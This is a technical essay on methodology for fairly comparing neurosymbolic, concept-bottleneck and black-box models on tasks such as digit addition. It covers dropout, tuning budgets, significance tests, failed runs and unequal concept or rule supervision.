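In the earlier example, the rule layer gave the correct sum a probability of 0.685. If dropout removes the unit for "the left digit is 1", that probability falls to 0.0052, and 58% of what remains comes from reading the digits as 0 and 3. (Doubling the surviving units changes these probabilities but not their proportions.) Training on the label 3 then strengthens 0 and 3 the most, so dropping the unit pushes the network towards a wrong reading.

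Researchers can avoid this by placing dropout earlier in the network. In the MNAdd-EvenOdd experiment of Bortolotti and colleagues, DeepProbLog, LTN and the CBM all have dropout after the first two convolutions, while the black box has none. According to *Categorical Perception* (2020), however, researchers usually apply stronger dropout to dense layers and little or none to the convolutions nearest the input. Anyone adding dropout to the black box would have to choose between copying the other models and following common practice.

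Dropout can also make the reasoning harder to learn. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) shows that dropout slows the learning of interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. The best dropout rate was high for data without important interactions and lower for data with them. Digit parity depends entirely on an interaction of this kind. A black box has to learn it, but a neurosymbolic model already has it in its rules, so a high dropout rate may hurt only the black box.

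Weight decay raises the same problem, since rules have no weights to shrink. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, Bortolotti and colleagues chose a decay of 0.1 for the black box and 0.0001 for DeepProbLog. Both models trained for 8,400 steps, or 40 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 32. If decay acts directly on the weights, it alone would shrink the black box's weights to 43% of their starting size and leave DeepProbLog's at more than 99.9%. Some versions of the Adam training algorithm add the decay to the gradient instead, so its effect also depends on the size of the gradients.

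### Three policies for dropout

Suppose two models gave these invented accuracies at three dropout rates.

| Dropout rate | Black box | Neurosymbolic model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 90% | 4 points |
| 0.2 | 91% | 92% | 1 point |
| 0.5 | 80% | 93% | 13 points |

The simplest policy is to use the same dropout rate for every model. But here the neurosymbolic lead could then be anywhere from 1 to 13 points depending on the rate chosen, even though the rate has nothing to do with rules.

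A second policy applies dropout at the same points in a shared encoder and nowhere after it. Both prediction layers then receive the same kind of noise, so this is the best policy for measuring what the rules add. The chosen rate can still suit one layer better than the other, so researchers should repeat the comparison at several rates and report all the results.

The third policy tunes the rate separately for each model with equal effort. In the example, this compares 93% with 91%, a gap of 2 points. This policy can show which family does best when built well, but not how much of the gap comes from the rules. The same three policies apply to weight decay, which researchers should tune together with dropout because both limit overfitting.

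### What experiments on concept models have found

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests dropout in CBMs with a side-channel, an extra path that carries information around the concepts. The researchers shuffled the concepts or the side-channel across test examples and measured how much accuracy fell. Higher dropout rates made the models rely more on concepts. On an image dataset with a complete concept set, concepts became more important than the side-channel at a rate of about 0.3, but when the set was incomplete this happened only at about 0.75. At a rate of 0.5, a model would therefore rely mainly on concepts with the complete set and mainly on the side-channel with the incomplete one.

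*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) varies the dropout rate on ImageNet and finds a "sweet spot". It also reports that a version without dropout and concept selection was more accurate because it used more concepts per image. Lowering the dropout rate and loosening the selection closed the accuracy gap.

Stammer and colleagues train AnyBottle's final layer with nested dropout, which cuts off the list of concepts at a random point. With 34 concepts, this keeps about half of them on average, much like ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.5. But the first concept is always kept, while the last is kept in only one step out of 34. Two models can therefore be trained very differently even if they drop the same share of their concepts.

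These experiments all concern CBMs, so they give little guidance on dropout rates for a model that multiplies concept probabilities. A study that compares the model families should include its own sweep over dropout rates.

### Tuning as a budget

Tuning means trying different training settings and keeping those that score best on validation data, which researchers hold back from training for this purpose. More trials usually find better settings, so a model's score depends partly on how much effort went into it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best validation score after n random trials:

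E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

The sum runs over the observed scores v. P is the share of trials that scored at or below v, or strictly below v. The bracket is the probability that v is the best of n scores.

Suppose a black box reached validation accuracies of 70, 74, 76, 78 and 80% in five random trials, and a neurosymbolic model reached 20, 40, 60, 90 and 95%. With n = 2 trials, the neurosymbolic model's best score is 95 with probability 1 − (4/5)² = 9/25. It is 90, 60, 40 or 20 with probability 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 or 1/25, respectively. The expected best score is therefore (9 × 95 + 7 × 90 + 5 × 60 + 3 × 40 + 20) / 25 = 77.0%.

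Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this formula gives values that are too low on average, because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Their alternative takes the best score from every possible set of n different trials and averages those scores. For n = 2, this is the average of the best scores from the ten possible pairs.

| Trials | Black box, Dodge | Neurosymbolic, Dodge | Black box, Tang | Neurosymbolic, Tang |
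|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.6 | 61.0 | 75.6 | 61.0 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 84.5 | 79.0 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 79.2 | 90.8 | 80.0 | 95.0 |

The black box does better with one trial, and the neurosymbolic model does better with three or more. With two trials, which does better depends on which formula is used. A paper that reported only the best scores, 80% for the black box and 95% for the neurosymbolic model, would not show that the neurosymbolic model is much harder to tune.

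Dodge and colleagues found similar reversals in real data. When they classified the sentiment of film reviews, logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten tuning trials, but a convolutional network did better with more. None of the fifty papers they sampled at random from a 2018 language-processing conference reported everything they recommend about tuning.

Neither formula shows how uncertain the curve is. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, compared two text classifiers using samples of 25 trials. In one sample, the second classifier overtook the first after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the formula. In another, it never did. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed trials, can also understate the uncertainty. Tang and colleagues found that 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by 20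 trials.

Lourie and colleagues derive reliable confidence bands for the curve of best score against number of tuning trials, and they recommend plotting the median best score instead of the mean. In their experiments, bounding the curve at 80% confidence took about 6.25 times as many trials as the curve covered, so a curve covering eight trials took 50. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes 30 random trials as in line with typical practice. By the same rule, that number would bound the curve for fewer than five trials.

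### Equal trials, equal time and equal search spaces

A budget of 50 trials per model is easy to check, but a trial can take much longer for one model than for another. When Derkinderen and colleagues timed models on digit addition, the neurosymbolic model took almost 14 times as long per batch as the black box. If whole training runs differed by the same factor, the black box could complete about 680 trials in the time the neurosymbolic model needed for 50.

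Equal time limits do not ensure equal tuning effort. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for models of biomedical tables, gave every model the same amount of time but warns that the searches were not equally thorough, because models differed in the compute needed for training, the number of failed attempts and the number of possible settings. It therefore also reports how many configurations were tried for each model and how many succeeded. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes three systems given the same nominal time limit. Two treated it as a hard stop, but the third used it only to decide whether to continue its loop. Reporting the time each system used would show such differences.

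Equal tuning effort is harder to define when one family has settings that the others lack. For LTN, Bortolotti and colleagues listed five values of the exponent p, three fuzzy-logic versions of "and", three of "or" and five of "implies". A full grid would have 5 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 225 combinations of these settings for each choice of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. The CBM had three possible weights for its concept labels, and the black box had no extra settings. Bortolotti and colleagues describe their method as a comprehensive grid search, so LTN probably had many more trials than the black box.

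Giving every model 50 trials covers only a small part of LTN's options, while giving every model a full grid means LTN gets 225 times as many trials as the black box. Extra trials raise the best validation score even when the extra settings have no effect. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 10 equivalent trials will be on average 1.5 points above the true mean, and the best of 100 will be 2.5 points above it. This gain disappears on test data not used for tuning.

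Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, show how to estimate how much extra search a model needs. Near the best settings, and ignoring random noise, the chance that a random trial scores within ε of the best possible score is proportional to ε^(d/2). Here d is the effective number of settings, which can be smaller than the number a researcher tunes. Halving the gap to the best possible score takes about 2^(d/2) times as many trials, or twice as many when d = 2 and eight times as many when d = 6. An extra setting with little influence therefore hardly slows the search.

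The fairest approach is to give every model the same number of random trials and publish the tuning curves, plotted against both the number of trials and computing time. Researchers should fix the range of each setting in advance, since a narrow range around good values makes any model look easy to tune. If only one family of models has a setting, that family's search should include it. If the designers recommend a value for that setting, an additional curve with the value fixed shows the performance a user would get without tuning it.

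### How tuning produced a gain in A-NeSI

*A-NESI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) attributes an improvement in accuracy to tuning and longer training. This neurosymbolic system keeps DeepProbLog's perception network but replaces its exact probability calculation with a neural network that approximates it. The change let the system add 15-digit numbers, which are far too long for DeepProbLog to handle.

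A-NeSI scored 97.66% on single digits and 95.96% on two-digit numbers, compared with 97.20% and 95.20% for DeepProbLog. Because A-NeSI only approximates DeepProbLog's calculation, van Krieken and colleagues believe the gain came from tuning and longer training. They didn't retrain DeepProbLog, but took its results from an earlier paper.

Tuning and training time may therefore account for differences of 0.5 to 0.8 points on this task. LTN's published lead over DeepProbLog with 30,000 training pairs is 0.8 points (98.0% against 97.2%), which is within that range. Anyone who copies a competitor's score from its original paper should expect an error of this size. It is better to retrain the competitor with the same tuning budget, if possible.

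### Choosing settings by the wrong score

Bortolotti and colleagues used macro F1 on validation data to choose settings, and F1 again to choose which checkpoint to keep from each training run. They don't specify in their appendix whether they used F1 for labels or for concepts, but the choice can determine the result. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, the correct reading of the digits and the 35 shortcuts get the same label score on the trained pairs, so even extensive tuning by label F1 would leave the choice between them to chance.

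Label F1 and concept F1 can diverge widely. On Kand-Logic, the CLIP model had a label F1 of 0.99 and a concept F1 of 0.32, while the CBM, which had also received a few concept labels, had 0.36 and 0.59. The choice between these models would therefore depend on which score was used for selection.

When a claim is about concepts, researchers should select each model's settings by its concept score on a small validation set with concept labels, using the same set for every model. These labels count as concept supervision even if no model trains on them. Users without concept labels could not repeat this selection, so the paper should also report each model's concept score under the settings with the highest task-label accuracy.

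Tuning can also go too far and select a setting that scores better on validation data but worse on new data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds that, where this effect occurred, it was about four times as large for CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, as for a neural network. The same tuning procedure can therefore inflate validation scores more for one type of model than for another, which is another reason to compare final scores only on separate test data.

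### Testing a difference between runs

Bortolotti and colleagues trained each model on MNAdd-EvenOdd with ten random seeds. The mean label F1 was 0.66 for LTN, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.57 for the black box, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming that both groups vary equally:

t = (0.66 − 0.57) / √(0.10²/10 + 0.38²/10) = 0.09 / 0.124 ≈ 0.7

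With about ten degrees of freedom, t would have to exceed roughly 2.2 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.19 to 0.37, so these runs do not establish which model is better. The next table applies the same test to other pairs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true means were equal.

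| Comparison | Mean label F1 | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog and LTN | 0.94 and 0.66 | 8.2 | Below 0.001 |
| DeepProbLog and black box | 0.94 and 0.57 | 3.1 | About 0.01 |
| DeepProbLog and CBM | 0.94 and 0.89 | 1.2 | About 0.3 |
| LTN and black box | 0.66 and 0.57 | 0.7 | About 0.5 |

Five models make ten possible pairs, and testing them all increases the chance of a false positive. A simple correction divides the 5% significance threshold by ten. DeepProbLog's lead over LTN would be significant at this stricter threshold, but its lead over the black box would not.

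### When some runs fail outright

The black box's F1 scores have a standard deviation of 0.38, which is too large for scores that cluster around their mean. About 20% of a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would fall below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for F1. More likely, some runs succeeded and others failed.

A failed run would probably score a macro F1 of 0.22, because half of the training pairs add up to 10, and a network that always answers 10 gets an F1 of 0.67 for that sum and 0 for the other two. Five runs at 0.22 and five at 0.92 would give a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.37, almost exactly the published figures. Other patterns could produce the same summary, so only the ten separate scores can show whether this happened. The black box's strong weight decay is one possible cause of such failures.

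Welch's test fits this situation poorly because, with only ten runs, it relies on the scores being roughly normal, and the mean of 0.57 may not describe any actual run. Lourie and colleagues showed in 2025 when the normality assumption is reasonable. They retrained an image classifier 128 times at each of eight settings, from poor to excellent. Good settings gave error rates that were close to normal, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points. The worst settings gave irregular scores with a larger spread. A very large spread may therefore mean that a model needs more tuning before anyone compares it.

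Neurosymbolic models also have failed runs. A version of A-NeSI that also learned from random samples was tested on finding the route with the lowest total weight across a 30-by-30 game map. Its mean accuracy was 67.6%, but six of the ten runs scored between 93.3% and 98.5% and the other four were stuck at about 25%. A competing method, I-MLE, averaged 93.7% with little variation, though in a somewhat different setup. I-MLE was more dependable, but A-NeSI's successful runs were about as accurate.

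Leaving out failed runs can greatly change a result. Van Krieken and colleagues rejected LTN's own published score for digit addition because it averaged the best ten of fifteen runs. They instead used another paper's result of 80.5%, with a standard deviation of 23.3. If three of fifteen runs stayed at 10% and the other twelve reached 98%, the mean of all fifteen would be 80.4%, while the mean of the best ten would be 98%. A model that always answers 9 would score roughly 10%. The actual failures were probably less complete, since this pattern would give a standard deviation of about 36.

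A small spread across seeds can be misleading too. Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog to compute the XOR of four bits, with a separate network for each bit. Over five seeds, concept accuracy averaged 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The answer stays correct whenever an even number of the networks swap 0 and 1. Six of the eight such patterns swap exactly two bits, which gives a concept accuracy of 50%. Five runs could therefore have nearly the same score while each misreads a different pair of bits.

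Researchers should plot every run and report the share of runs that succeeded and the median score among those runs, rather than only a mean and standard deviation. They need to define success before seeing the results, for example as a score at least halfway between that of a constant answer and a perfect one. They should also give a confidence interval for the success rate. If five of ten runs succeed, the 95% interval is 19% to 81%, so ten seeds are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Settling the comparison of means by adding runs would take a lot of computation, because detecting a true difference of 0.09 between LTN and the black box with 80% probability would require about 150 runs of each.

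A failed run matters less to someone choosing a model if they can detect it. If the black box really does score 0.92 in half its runs, a user can train it three times and keep the run with the best validation score, which gives an 87.5% chance of at least one success. It would then be a better choice than LTN for label accuracy on this task, despite its lower mean, though the two extra runs must count towards its tuning budget. Restarting does not help in the same way with a reasoning shortcut, because a run that learns the wrong concepts can still have a perfect validation score for its labels.

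## Accounting for labels and rules that only some models receive

Two models can have the same encoder, dropout and tuning budget and still train on different information. In digit addition, the neurosymbolic model is given the definition of addition, which the black box lacks. A concept-bottleneck model trains on concept labels, which a black box usually doesn't have. The table lists what six models receive. The last three are black boxes that get the extra information in another way.

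| Model | Answer labels | Concept labels | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | Yes | No | No |
| CBM | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neurosymbolic model | Yes | Usually none | Yes, in training and in use |
| Black box with an extra concept output | Yes | Yes | No |
| Black box with a penalty for breaking the rule | Yes | No | In training only |
| Black box with a pretrained, frozen prediction layer | Yes | No | Through examples generated from the rule |

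Published comparisons often mix these levels of supervision. For example, NS-DR needed object labels and question programs, while Aloe needed only answers. In rsbench, the CBM had a few concept labels on Kand-Logic.

### Why equal architecture is not enough

A network's architecture limits what it can compute, but the training information determines which of the possible solutions it finds. When the task is to add two digits shown in images, a learned layer must learn the sum of each of the 100 digit pairs from examples, while a neurosymbolic model has all 100 sums before it processes any images. Adding layers or parameters to the black-box model would not supply those sums.

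*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), an extended account of that system, shows how much the table helps as labels become scarce. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Labelled pairs | Black box | DeepProbLog | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 3.7 |
| 3,000 | 78.3 | 92.2 | 13.9 |
| 300 | 23.6 | 67.2 | 43.6 |

With 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points, so the rule did not make training reliable.

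Critics can fairly object that these gaps measure the value of a fact that only one model had, and so provide little evidence about whether explicit rules are a better way to reason. Defenders reply that neurosymbolic models are meant to accept such facts. They argue that someone who has a correct rule has no reason to withhold it, and that nobody would use a neurosymbolic model without its rule.

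The design also makes it easy to add further knowledge. In another experiment in the extended DeepProbLog paper, 80% of the training labels were random numbers. DeepProbLog scored 46.4%, which rose to 73.2% when its program allowed for some labels being random. The black box scored 8.8%, but it was not given the equivalent help, a noise-tolerant training method.

The defenders are right if they mean that people who know the rule should choose DeepProbLog over an ordinary network, and the comparison above is enough to support that. But testing whether explicit rules make better use of the same knowledge requires a comparison with a black box that is also given the rule.

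### Concept labels without a bottleneck

A black box can learn from concept labels through a second output that predicts the concepts. Training minimises the answer error plus a weighted concept error, as in a joint CBM, but the model does not compute its answer from the predicted concepts. Koh and colleagues tested this design and tuned the weight on the concept error. The x-ray figures are root mean squared errors on a grading scale from 0 to 3.

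| Model | Concept labels | Bird species error | X-ray grading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No | 17.3% | 0.443 |
| Standard model, with a layer as narrow as the CBM's | No | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Black box with an extra concept output | Yes | 16.2% | 0.425 |
| Joint CBM | Yes | 19.9% | 0.418 |

Giving a black box the same labels as the CBM changes both comparisons. On birds, the CBM trails the standard model by 2.4 points and the black box with labels by 3.7 points. On x-rays, the CBM's lead shrinks from 0.023 to 0.007, so a black box can get about 70% of the apparent benefit from the labels alone. The remaining 0.007 is only slightly larger than that black box's standard deviation between seeds, about 0.005.

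This baseline is useful only for comparing accuracy. A user who corrects one of its predicted concepts changes nothing about the answer.

Koh and colleagues also found that a sequential CBM trained on about 25% of the x-ray data matched the standard model trained on all of it. But each x-ray came with one grade and ten concept labels, so the CBM used 25 × 11 = 275 labels for every 100 the standard model used. That can still be worthwhile in medicine, where a new x-ray may be expensive and a doctor who is already grading one can add the concepts cheaply.

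On the bird task, counting concept labels per photograph would be misleading because the researchers replaced the original attribute labels with the majority value for each species. For example, all crows have the same wing colour in the training data. The concept labels therefore amount to one table of 200 species by 112 attributes, or 22,400 entries. More photographs add nothing to that table, so it is closer to a rule than to a set of labels.

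### A penalty for breaking the rule

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turn a rule into a training penalty. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the network's probabilities for a set of yes-or-no outputs, the semantic loss is, up to a constant factor,

L = −log Σ Π pᵢ · Π (1 − pⱼ)

The sum runs over every combination of outputs that obeys the rule. Within each combination, i indexes the "yes" outputs and j the "no" outputs. The sum equals the probability that the outputs obey the rule if each is drawn independently, so the penalty is zero when they are certain to obey it.

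For digit addition, a black box could keep its output for the sum and gain two more, one for each digit. If q(s) is its probability for the sum s, the corresponding penalty is

L = −log Σ p(a|x₁) · p(b|x₂) · q(a + b), over all 100 pairs

Suppose the network assigns probability 1 to the digits being 1 and 2 but only 0.6 to the sum being 3. The penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and training can reduce it by raising q(3). The penalty also works on unlabelled pairs. Replacing q with a known sum turns the formula into DeepProbLog's own training error. The two systems then differ in how they answer, because the black box still takes the sum from its own output, which may contradict the digits it predicts.

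Xu and colleagues measured how well a network learns a rule in this way. A five-layer perceptron had to mark the shortest route across a 4-by-4 grid with some connections removed. They used 60% of the 1,600 examples for training.

| Test result | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Individual connections right | 85.9% | 83.1% |
| Output is a valid route | 7.0% | 69.9% |
| Whole route right | 5.6% | 28.5% |

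The penalty made valid routes ten times as common, but 30% of the outputs still broke the rule. A neurosymbolic model that enforces the rule would have an advantage here even when both models receive the same information. DeepLog's results on two-digit addition fit the same pattern, with rules built into the architecture doing much better than rules added to the loss.

A rule-based penalty should also be compared with a penalty that contains no rule. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues with 100 labelled handwritten digits and thousands of unlabelled ones, a network that ignored the unlabelled images reached 78.5% accuracy. Training on those images with a semantic loss, which penalises any output other than exactly one digit, raised accuracy to 98.4%. Using a general penalty for uncertain predictions instead gave 96.3%, so most of the 20-point gain did not require the rule. When all the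 images were labelled, the semantic loss made almost no difference (99.36% with it, 99.34% without).

### A prediction layer that already knows addition

A black box can also learn the rule before it sees any images. For digit addition, the procedure has five steps.

1. Take the 64-unit perceptron from the earlier size comparison, which turns 20 digit probabilities into 19 sums.
2. Train it on all 100 digit pairs, with a probability of 1 for each correct digit, until it gets every sum right.
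3. Continue training on uncertain inputs. Draw a random set of ten probabilities for each position, draw one digit from each set, and use their sum as the label.
4. Freeze the perceptron and attach it to an untrained digit encoder.
5. Train the encoder on the same image pairs and sums as DeepProbLog.

Both models then have the same 218,356 trainable parameters, the same labels and the same knowledge of addition.

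Step 3 is easy to leave out, but it matters because an untrained encoder produces uncertain predictions, and a layer can get all 100 clean pairs right while handling uncertain ones badly. The linear layer described earlier, for example, favoured the sum 6 when the left digit could equally be a 1 or a 7 and the right digit was a 2. If the correct sum is 3, the layer gives it a probability of about 0.00007 after a softmax, compared with 0.5 under the addition rule. The layer's training signal is also wrong, because only the average counts, so moving probability from 7 to 0 helps more than moving it from 7 to 1.

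The closest published test is A-NeSI, in which van Krieken and colleagues trained a neural prediction network on examples generated from the rule. The system could answer with that network or by applying the exact rule to the most probable digits. They also quote results for a neural network from another system, Embed2Sym, that learned without the rule. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Digits per number | Neural, without the rule | A-NeSI, neural answer | A-NeSI, exact rule for the answer |
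|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| 2 | 84.4 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 92.5 | 92.6 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 54.7 | 75.9 |

On numbers of up to four digits, the network that had learned the rule from generated examples did as well as the rule itself. Most of the large gap between networks and rules on four-digit addition therefore seems to come from knowledge of the rule, which a network can learn. When the researchers trained the prediction network only on the encoder's outputs instead of randomly drawn probabilities, single-digit accuracy fell to 76.5%. Those outputs were nearly uniform early in training, and the network learned to ignore them.

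A-NeSI differs from the five steps only in that its prediction network kept training alongside the encoder on the addition task. Van Krieken and colleagues froze the network in their route-finding task, where accuracy was 94.6% on 12-by-12 maps but 17.1% on 30-by-30 maps. They believe the prediction network was too inaccurate on the larger maps to train the encoder well.

If DeepProbLog still beats the frozen-layer model, two more runs can locate the cause.

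| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Layer learned from scratch against frozen layer | The value of knowing the addition table |
| Frozen layer against exact rules swapped in after training | The layer's mistakes when it answers |
| Encoder trained through the frozen layer against encoder trained through the rules, both answering with exact rules | The harm done by the layer's inexact training signals |

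At 15 digits, A-NeSI gained 21 points when the exact rule replaced its neural arithmetic, so its encoder was good and the weakness was in the arithmetic. Such a gap is evidence for exact computation, but it would not show that the black box lacked information. If the frozen layer matched the addition formula on every input, the two models would compute the same function and receive the same training signals, so any gap would have to come from chance or different settings. The layer's match with the formula is therefore worth checking on both clean and uncertain inputs before interpreting the result.

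### Accuracy with fewer answer labels

In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested on several kinds of task whether neurosymbolic models need less training data. Within each task, the neural and neurosymbolic models used the same type of perception network. On the digit tasks, the neural model followed it with a two-layer perceptron and the neurosymbolic model with a Scallop program. The researchers kept the test sets fixed and reduced the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

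| Task | Model | 5% of data | 10% | 25% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three digits | Neural | 17.8 | 27.9 | 93.1 | 97.5 |
| | Neurosymbolic | 91.7 | 94.5 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| How many of three digits are a 3 or a 4 | Neural | 93.0 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 98.8 |
| | Neurosymbolic | 95.0 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Neural | 41.1 | 50.1 | 58.8 | 77.2 |
| | Neurosymbolic | 30.1 | 41.5 | 51.6 | 71.3 |
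| Spoken words | Neural | 44.6 | 57.9 | 75.6 | 86.2 |
| | Neurosymbolic | 42.1 | 55.8 | 74.8 | 87.7 |

With 5% of the data, the rules raised accuracy by 74 points on the sum task and 2 points on the count task, although both tasks used the same kind of image. On photographs, the neurosymbolic model was less accurate at every data size.

Richards and colleagues conclude that rules save data mainly when the operation is known and the classes are very unequal in size. Class imbalance alone can't explain why the rule helps more when the task is to sum digits than when it is to count them. If all digits are equally common, the most frequent sum of three digits occurs 75 times as often as the rarest, and the most frequent count occurs 64 times as often as the rarest. The tasks differ much more in the number of possible answers, 28 for the sum and 4 for the count, so a network has far more to learn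 about the sum without the rule.

A rule can be correct and still add little, as the photograph task shows. The rule there is a table that defines each of the ten classes by a unique combination of 11 concepts, such as "has wheels" and "is a mammal", so the class label already determines all the concepts. The table also requires the network to find wheels on aircraft that have retracted them.

None of the neural models in this study received the rule in another form, so the 74-point difference combines the effects of the rule and the model's design. The difference might be much smaller against a frozen-layer baseline.

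### Equal label totals in the NeSyGPT study

In *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2024) matched the number of labels more carefully. Their system, NeSyGPT, uses images with concept labels to fine-tune BLIP, a pretrained model that answers questions about images. A symbolic learner then finds rules that explain a small set of answer labels. They compared NeSyGPT with a fully neural system that combined a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, with a neural reasoning network. This system received the same numbers of concept and answer labels, in the same two stages. They repeated each experiment five times.

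With 100 labelled digits and 100 labelled sums, NeSyGPT reached 84.9% on digit addition. It read single digits with 92.2% accuracy, which would make both digits correct about 85% of the time (0.922²), so almost all its errors came from misread digits. The neural baseline did poorly with so few labels. On a harder task about diseased plants, the baseline failed with 100 answer labels but came close to 90% with 5,000. NeSyGPT scored 98.5% on that task with 760 concept labels and 100 answer labels.

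Two other differences favoured NeSyGPT. BLIP had learned from much larger collections of images and text than the vision transformer had. The symbolic learner, unlike the neural network, also had a set of possible rules to select from. The researchers had written this set, and for the arithmetic tasks it included addition.

FF-NSL, another system in the study, combines a symbolic learner with the same vision transformer that the neural network uses, so the two don't differ in pretraining. On digit addition, its accuracy curve was similar to NeSyGPT's but lower. Pretraining therefore doesn't explain the whole advantage over the neural network, though the menu still might.

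Some other systems in the study can learn only from answers, so Cunnington and colleagues gave them the same total number of labels, all for answers. At the largest setting for addition, these systems received 1,100 labelled sums instead of 1,000 labelled digits and 100 labelled sums. A person would have to look at 2,200 images to label the 1,100 sums, but only 1,200 to label the mixed set. Papers should report the two kinds of label separately, because a single total doesn't show this difference.

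### When rules and answers determine the concepts

A neurosymbolic model needs concept labels for some tasks but not for others. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He and Li, 2025) shows how to tell from the task alone whether they are needed. It treats the reading of each digit as an unknown and each training example as a constraint on the unknowns. If only one set of readings satisfies all the constraints, the model will learn the correct concepts given enough answer labels. If several sets do, no number of answer labels guarantees that the model will learn the correct concepts.

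The proof assumes that the network maps all images of the same digit to the same output and different digits to different outputs. Pretraining can make a network nearly satisfy this assumption, but a flexible network trained from scratch may violate it.

When several sets of readings fit, the number of digits on which they disagree matters more than the number of sets. If the sets disagree on d of L equally common concepts, the average concept error with unlimited data is at most d/L. The table applies this bound to tasks with two digits. "Modulo 9" means the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 9.

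| Answer the model learns from | Readings that fit | Digits in dispute | Lowest guaranteed digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Sum modulo 9 | 2 | 2 | 80% |
| Sum modulo 10 | 2 | 10 | 0% |
| Sum modulo 2 and sum modulo 3 | 16 | 8 | 20% |
| Sum modulo 3 and sum modulo 4 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Sum, with only the MNAdd-EvenOdd pairs | 2 | 10 | 0% |

A model can swap only 0 and 9 in the modulo 9 task, but it can shift every digit by five in the modulo 10 task, so that 0 becomes 5 and 6 becomes 1. Both tasks have two solutions, but the modulo 10 task does not guarantee that any concept is correct.

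Training on two tasks at once can remove the ambiguity. Remainders modulo 2 and 3 together give the remainder modulo 6, which still allows a model to swap 0 with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 8, and 3 with 9. Remainders modulo 3 and 4 together leave only the correct reading, although either alone leaves all ten digits ambiguous. Experiments by He and Li on handwritten digits confirmed both results.

On MNAdd-EvenOdd, the assumption rules out all but two of the 36 readings found earlier, because the other 34 assign the same value to at least two digits. One of the remaining two is correct, and the other again shifts every digit by five. A single labelled digit would be enough to rule out the wrong one.

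The theory also gives a sufficient number of answer labels when the solution is unique:

N > (1/κ) · ln(B/ε)

B is the number of possible concept combinations, κ is the probability of the rarest one, and ε is the acceptable concept error. For ordinary digit addition with ε = 1%, the formula gives 100 × ln(100/0.01), or about 920 pairs. DeepProbLog reached only 92.2% accuracy with 3,000 pairs, which suggests that much of its data went into learning to group the images, a step the theory assumes is already done.

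An experiment in the extended DeepProbLog paper tests the effect of a few concept labels when the rule allows several solutions. Each image contains two different coins, and the label says whether they show the same side. Two networks, one for each coin, have to learn heads and tails. Both networks can swap the names "heads" and "tails", or each can learn the other's coin, without changing the answer. Some extra examples also give the side of one coin. The table shows the results of 100 runs at each setting.

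| Extra labelled examples | Intended concepts | Other valid solution | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Ten examples determined the names and also cut failed runs from 56% to 7%. Giving them to only one model in a comparison could therefore change that model's label accuracy as well as its concept accuracy.

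### Plotting labels and stating the cost of rules

Researchers should plot accuracy against the number of answer labels, with a separate curve for each number of concept labels. Both counts should include labels used for tuning. For digit addition, combining 300, 3,000 and 30,000 answer labels with 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 digit labels gives 12 settings. Researchers should run every model that can use both kinds of label in all 12 settings, including the black box with an extra concept output. A second plot should show concept accuracy for the same runs.

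Small training sets vary widely, so each size needs several random draws. *NeuPSL* (2022), which compares a neurosymbolic system with DeepProbLog, LTN and neural baselines, drew ten training sets at each of three sizes (600, 6,000 and 50,000 digit images), then paired the images into sums. It also redrew the validation and test sets each time.

Such curves show how many labels a rule saves. In the DeepProbLog results, the black box needed 30,000 pairs to pass the accuracy DeepProbLog reached with 3,000. If labelling a pair takes five seconds, the extra 27,000 take 37.5 hours. The addition rule is one line long and takes a few minutes to write, so it is worth writing. A rule that took a specialist two weeks to write and test would be worth writing only if it could serve many tasks.

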